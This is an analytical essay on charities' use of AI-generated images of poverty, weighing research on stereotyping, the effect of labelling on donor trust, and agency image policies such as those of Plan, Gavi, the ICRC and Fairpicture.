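Alenichev collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty that individuals or NGOs had used in social media campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. They showed scenes such as children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) called the phenomenon "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a two-page comment in The Lancet Global Health.

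Wilkins, in *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, explains that the older genre used real people to sell viewers the fantasy that their donation would solve the problem. The new number means that the sufferer is now invented too. Most of the visual features, such as the empty plate and the cracked earth, are unchanged.

The collection is good evidence that such campaigns exist, but not of how common they are, because Alenichev was looking for stereotyped pictures and included some posted by individuals. Kershaw also objects to Alenichev's remark to The Guardian that organisations like synthetic images because "you don't need to bother with consent". Furniture Bank had no consent process to skip, but the remark does fit an agency that buys a ready-made picture of a refugee child when it could have asked a family it works with.

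A larger collection came in March 2026 from David Girling and Deborah Adesina, who had earlier counted the people in British newspaper adverts. Their report, *Artificial Authenticity*, covers 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty, Plan and the WHO. The University of East Anglia, where Girling works, summarises the results:

- Nearly 70% of the images looked like photographs.
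- Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, followed by the environment with 35 and human rights with 32.
- About 85% carried a suitable label.

These percentages count each image equally, so organisations that made more images affect them more. Kershaw writes that 39 of the 171 images, or 23%, came from Furniture Bank. If Girling and Adesina classed all of these as poverty images, this Canadian charity supplied about three-quarters of that category. The report is therefore weak evidence about how charities depict Africa, but Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) quotes its conclusion that AI images recreate "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability".

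The 15% of images that were unlabelled in the East Anglia collection is probably too low a figure for charities in general, because researchers can easily miss unlabelled AI images. In the Saltways survey, 56% of organisations using AI images did not label them consistently, according to Charity Digital. That is only about ten organisations, but it also suggests that unlabelled images are more common.

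### Comments about the picture instead of the cause

Girling and Adesina also analysed more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the images were authentic, 122 criticised their technical quality, and only 80 discussed the humanitarian issue. When images were unlabelled, commenters tended to investigate whether they were real. Labelled images also drew criticism, sometimes for reasons unrelated to who was pictured. WWF Denmark, for instance, drew complaints for promoting sustainability with tools that use a lot of energy.

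Bond's *Artificial authenticity*, a summary for British aid agencies, concludes that the cause was "lost in the noise". But the researchers did not compare these comments with comments on ordinary charity photographs. People online often argue about a charity's spending or politics, so comments on ordinary photographs may also rarely be about the cause. Commenters may not be typical of donors, and many may never have donated.

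The study did not measure donations, so it can't show that AI images cost charities money. A campaign could attract many hostile comments and still raise more than usual. The study's finding that donors often value an "authentic witness" over the privacy of the person shown has the same weakness, because it also rests on comments. Some commenters welcomed AI as a way to protect vulnerable people.

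### What people give when they know

Experiments on donors have to separate the effect of the picture from the effect of learning that AI made it. *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) was an early study of the second effect. When participants knew that AI had generated a child's face, they felt less empathy, expected to feel less guilty about giving nothing, and were less willing to donate. Appeals did better when the charity gave an ethical reason for using AI. Participants found AI images acceptable in extraordinary circumstances, and the results were then likely to be similar to those with real photographs. The experiments measured donation intentions, and image models have improved a great deal since.

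In *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, Baek, Kim and Kim (2024) showed 180 Americans an advert for the wildlife charity WWF with a picture made by DALL-E 3. One group read a label saying that artificial intelligence had generated the picture, and the other read a false label crediting "a professional wildlife photographer". Participants then decided how much of a possible $2 bonus to donate. Those who read the AI label offered an average of $1.20, and those who read the false label offered $1.61, a barely significant difference (p = .046).

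The figures contain an error. When every amount lies between $0 and $2, the standard deviation, which measures how much the amounts vary, can't be much above

√(average × (2 − average))

which gives $0.98 for the AI group and $0.79 for the other. Baek and colleagues report $1.32 and $1.35. Either these numbers are wrong or some recorded donations were above the limit, so the 41-cent gap needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The picture also showed no suffering person. In another of their studies, with 226 people and an AI-generated picture of someone in need, an AI label lowered the advert's credibility from 4.19 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with no label.

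Other studies have also generally found that labels reduce trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. It also cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they thought AI had made them. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that disclosing AI use made real crowdfunding campaigns less successful, by an amount that depended on the wording. Those campaigns were for creative projects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to famine appeals.

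*Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?* (Song and Song, 2026) reports four studies of donation adverts. People generally found the AI-generated adverts less credible and were less willing to give, but the result reversed when the adverts included concrete predictions about the future. Song and Song reasoned that people see AI as able to plan but not to feel. If so, people may be most suspicious of AI in emotional close-ups, which are the pictures charities are most tempted to generate with it.

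Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals, tested pictures without labels on Meta's platforms during Ramadan in 2023. The experiment compared a photograph of a girl in Sudan with an AI version of the same scene, using the same text, audience and budget. In *Charity Right* (2025), Abbas reports that the two kinds of image raised "almost identical" amounts, but gives no figures.

The charity also published results from Reddit in *AI vs Team* (2023). The AI pictures received 723 clicks from 486,901 appearances (0.15%), and the photographs 815 clicks from 342,247 (0.24%), so people clicked on the photographs about 60% more often. This gap is far too large for chance, though Reddit may have shown the two sets of adverts to different kinds of people, and a click does not necessarily lead to a donation. The charity also reports 0.24% for the photographs but gives 0.21% for the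 AI pictures. Dividing the AI clicks by the number of times the photographs appeared gives 0.21%, which is probably how the mistake arose.

If the Meta result is right, an unlabelled AI picture can raise about as much money as a photograph. The other studies suggest that labelling a picture as AI-generated reduces giving, so a charity would have a financial reason to leave the label off. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes evidence that people distrust AI-written text mainly where they believe it is mixed with human writing. If the same is true of pictures, charities that publish only real photographs would lose trust because other charities use AI pictures. *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering in the age of images* (2025) reports that people already suspect some real images of being fabricated.

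People who discover an undisclosed AI image might stop giving altogether, but no experiment has followed donors for long enough to find out. In the survey reported in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 55% said they would be discouraged from giving to an appeal with AI images if they knew that no staff member had checked it for accuracy. The question combines the use of AI with a lack of checking, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a well-checked AI image.

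### What the agencies' rules say

Most of these rules date from shortly before the 2025 Guardian investigation or after it. Plan told Down that it had adopted guidance that year against using AI to depict individual children. Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical photography, wrote *The Fair Imagery Manifesto*, a set of eleven commitments that any organisation can sign. Hann explains that the Dutch peacebuilding agency Mensen met een Missie has so far chosen not to use any AI images.

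| Organisation | What it restricts | What it accepts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan International | AI depictions of individual children | not stated | not stated |
| Gavi | AI depictions of real people, communities or settings | abstract illustration, non-realistic animation | not stated |
| ICRC | AI content that viewers could confuse with reality | other AI content, until its full policy appears | always |
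| Fairpicture's manifesto | realistic AI suffering; AI depictions of real people or events | icons, diagrams, animation-style pictures | always, with the prompt where feasible |
| Mensen met een Missie | all AI images, for now | none | not needed |
| Saltways guidelines | images that could mislead viewers | abstract illustrations, data graphics | always, in plain language |

The wording of these guidelines matters in borderline cases. Plan's guidance would cover the girl with the black eye, but perhaps not a crowd of hungry children or an adult refugee. An invented nurse is not a "real person" under Gavi's rule, but a picture of her in a Malawian clinic would presumably count as depicting a real community or setting. The ICRC's paragraph on AI would allow a clearly labelled picture of a starving African child, although its separate advice on stereotypes warns that humanitarian pictures already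 show African poverty too often.

Health Action International, based in Amsterdam, took a different approach when it added AI to its image policy. Its central principle is that pictures should be "equitable, accurate, and serve to counter stereotypes", whatever tool made them. The principle therefore covers white saviour photographs, which a ban on AI does not, but compliance is much harder to check than with a rule against photorealistic AI.

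### Which rules the evidence supports

The case for labels rests on honesty, because the evidence suggests that they reduce trust and perhaps donations. A donor who mistakes an invented child for a real one is giving on the basis of false evidence. Few people would excuse a charity for exaggerating its achievements because doing so raised more money. Since labels may reduce donations, voluntary labelling puts honest charities at a disadvantage, so a regulator or a network of agencies has good reason to require it.

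The EU's AI Act already requires anyone who uses AI to produce a "deep fake" to disclose it, according to a provision quoted by Charity Digital. Bracegirdle describes the duty as covering any AI-generated image, but the quoted wording is narrower, since an obvious cartoon would be hard to call a deepfake. In the Saltways research, 94% were unaware of their legal obligations or unclear about them.

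Bracegirdle also advises charities to state why they used AI, for example to protect someone's privacy. Arango and colleagues found that stating an ethical motive helped, which supports this advice. The stated reason must be true, so a charity that bought a £60 stock picture to save money could not claim that it was protecting a survivor.

Bond and the Saltways both recommend moving away from photorealism. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* supports this advice, finding that people were more likely to judge AI images authentic when they looked realistic. A drawing is still recognisable as a drawing when someone reposts it without its caption. According to Bond, the East Anglia study also found that photorealistic images drew the most criticism, though that comparison did not control for subject or organisation. None of the donor experiments compared a drawing with a photorealistic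 AI image. Avoiding photorealism also does not remove stereotypes, since a cartoon of a white doctor among passive African children is still a white saviour image.

Involving the people depicted is the rule most likely to catch a stereotype. The East Anglia report recommends that they help write the prompts and approve the final pictures. No experiment has tested this for AI campaigns, but the evidence from similar work is encouraging. Ghanaian students in *Going PLACES* noticed mistakes that outsiders would probably have missed, and Amref's leaflet by a Kenyan health worker did not raise less than the charity's own. Reviewers can disagree, as the Nigerian raters did, so a charity should ask several people and let them reject the picture, not just comment on it. Alenichev told Hann that projects of this kind are "expensive and time-consuming", so a charity that follows the rule will lose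 some of the savings that made AI attractive.

The evidence for a complete ban on photorealistic AI people is mixed. A ban would have prevented the UN video and is easier to enforce than a rule about stereotypes, but it would also have prevented Furniture Bank's postcard, which deceived no one who read its title. Gavi can afford a ban because it already pays for local photography. For an organisation that can't, a reasonable exception would require a clear label, approval by people from the group shown, and either a real need for privacy or no affordable alternative.

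Fairpicture's manifesto asks for prompts to be published, but a prompt would only partly show how a charity got its image. A charity could type "a mother and child in Mali" and receive a picture of misery because the model added the hardship. It could also generate twenty pictures and pick the saddest. The published prompt would show neither. At the Fairpicture panel, Alenichev said that agencies have long sent human photographers written briefs, often in "quite charged language", and would be very uncomfortable publishing them. A consistent rule would require publishing both prompts and briefs.

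The rules also need to cover changes to real photographs. Bracegirdle found organisations using AI to extend the edges of a photograph or remove its background, usually without thinking of this as using AI. The person shown agreed to a particular picture, but probably not to having it altered or uploaded to software that may train on it. The ICRC's guidelines forbid staff to manipulate elements in an image, which would rule out most such changes. Fairpicture's manifesto requires only that heavy manipulation be labelled, which would inform donors without resolving the lack of consent.
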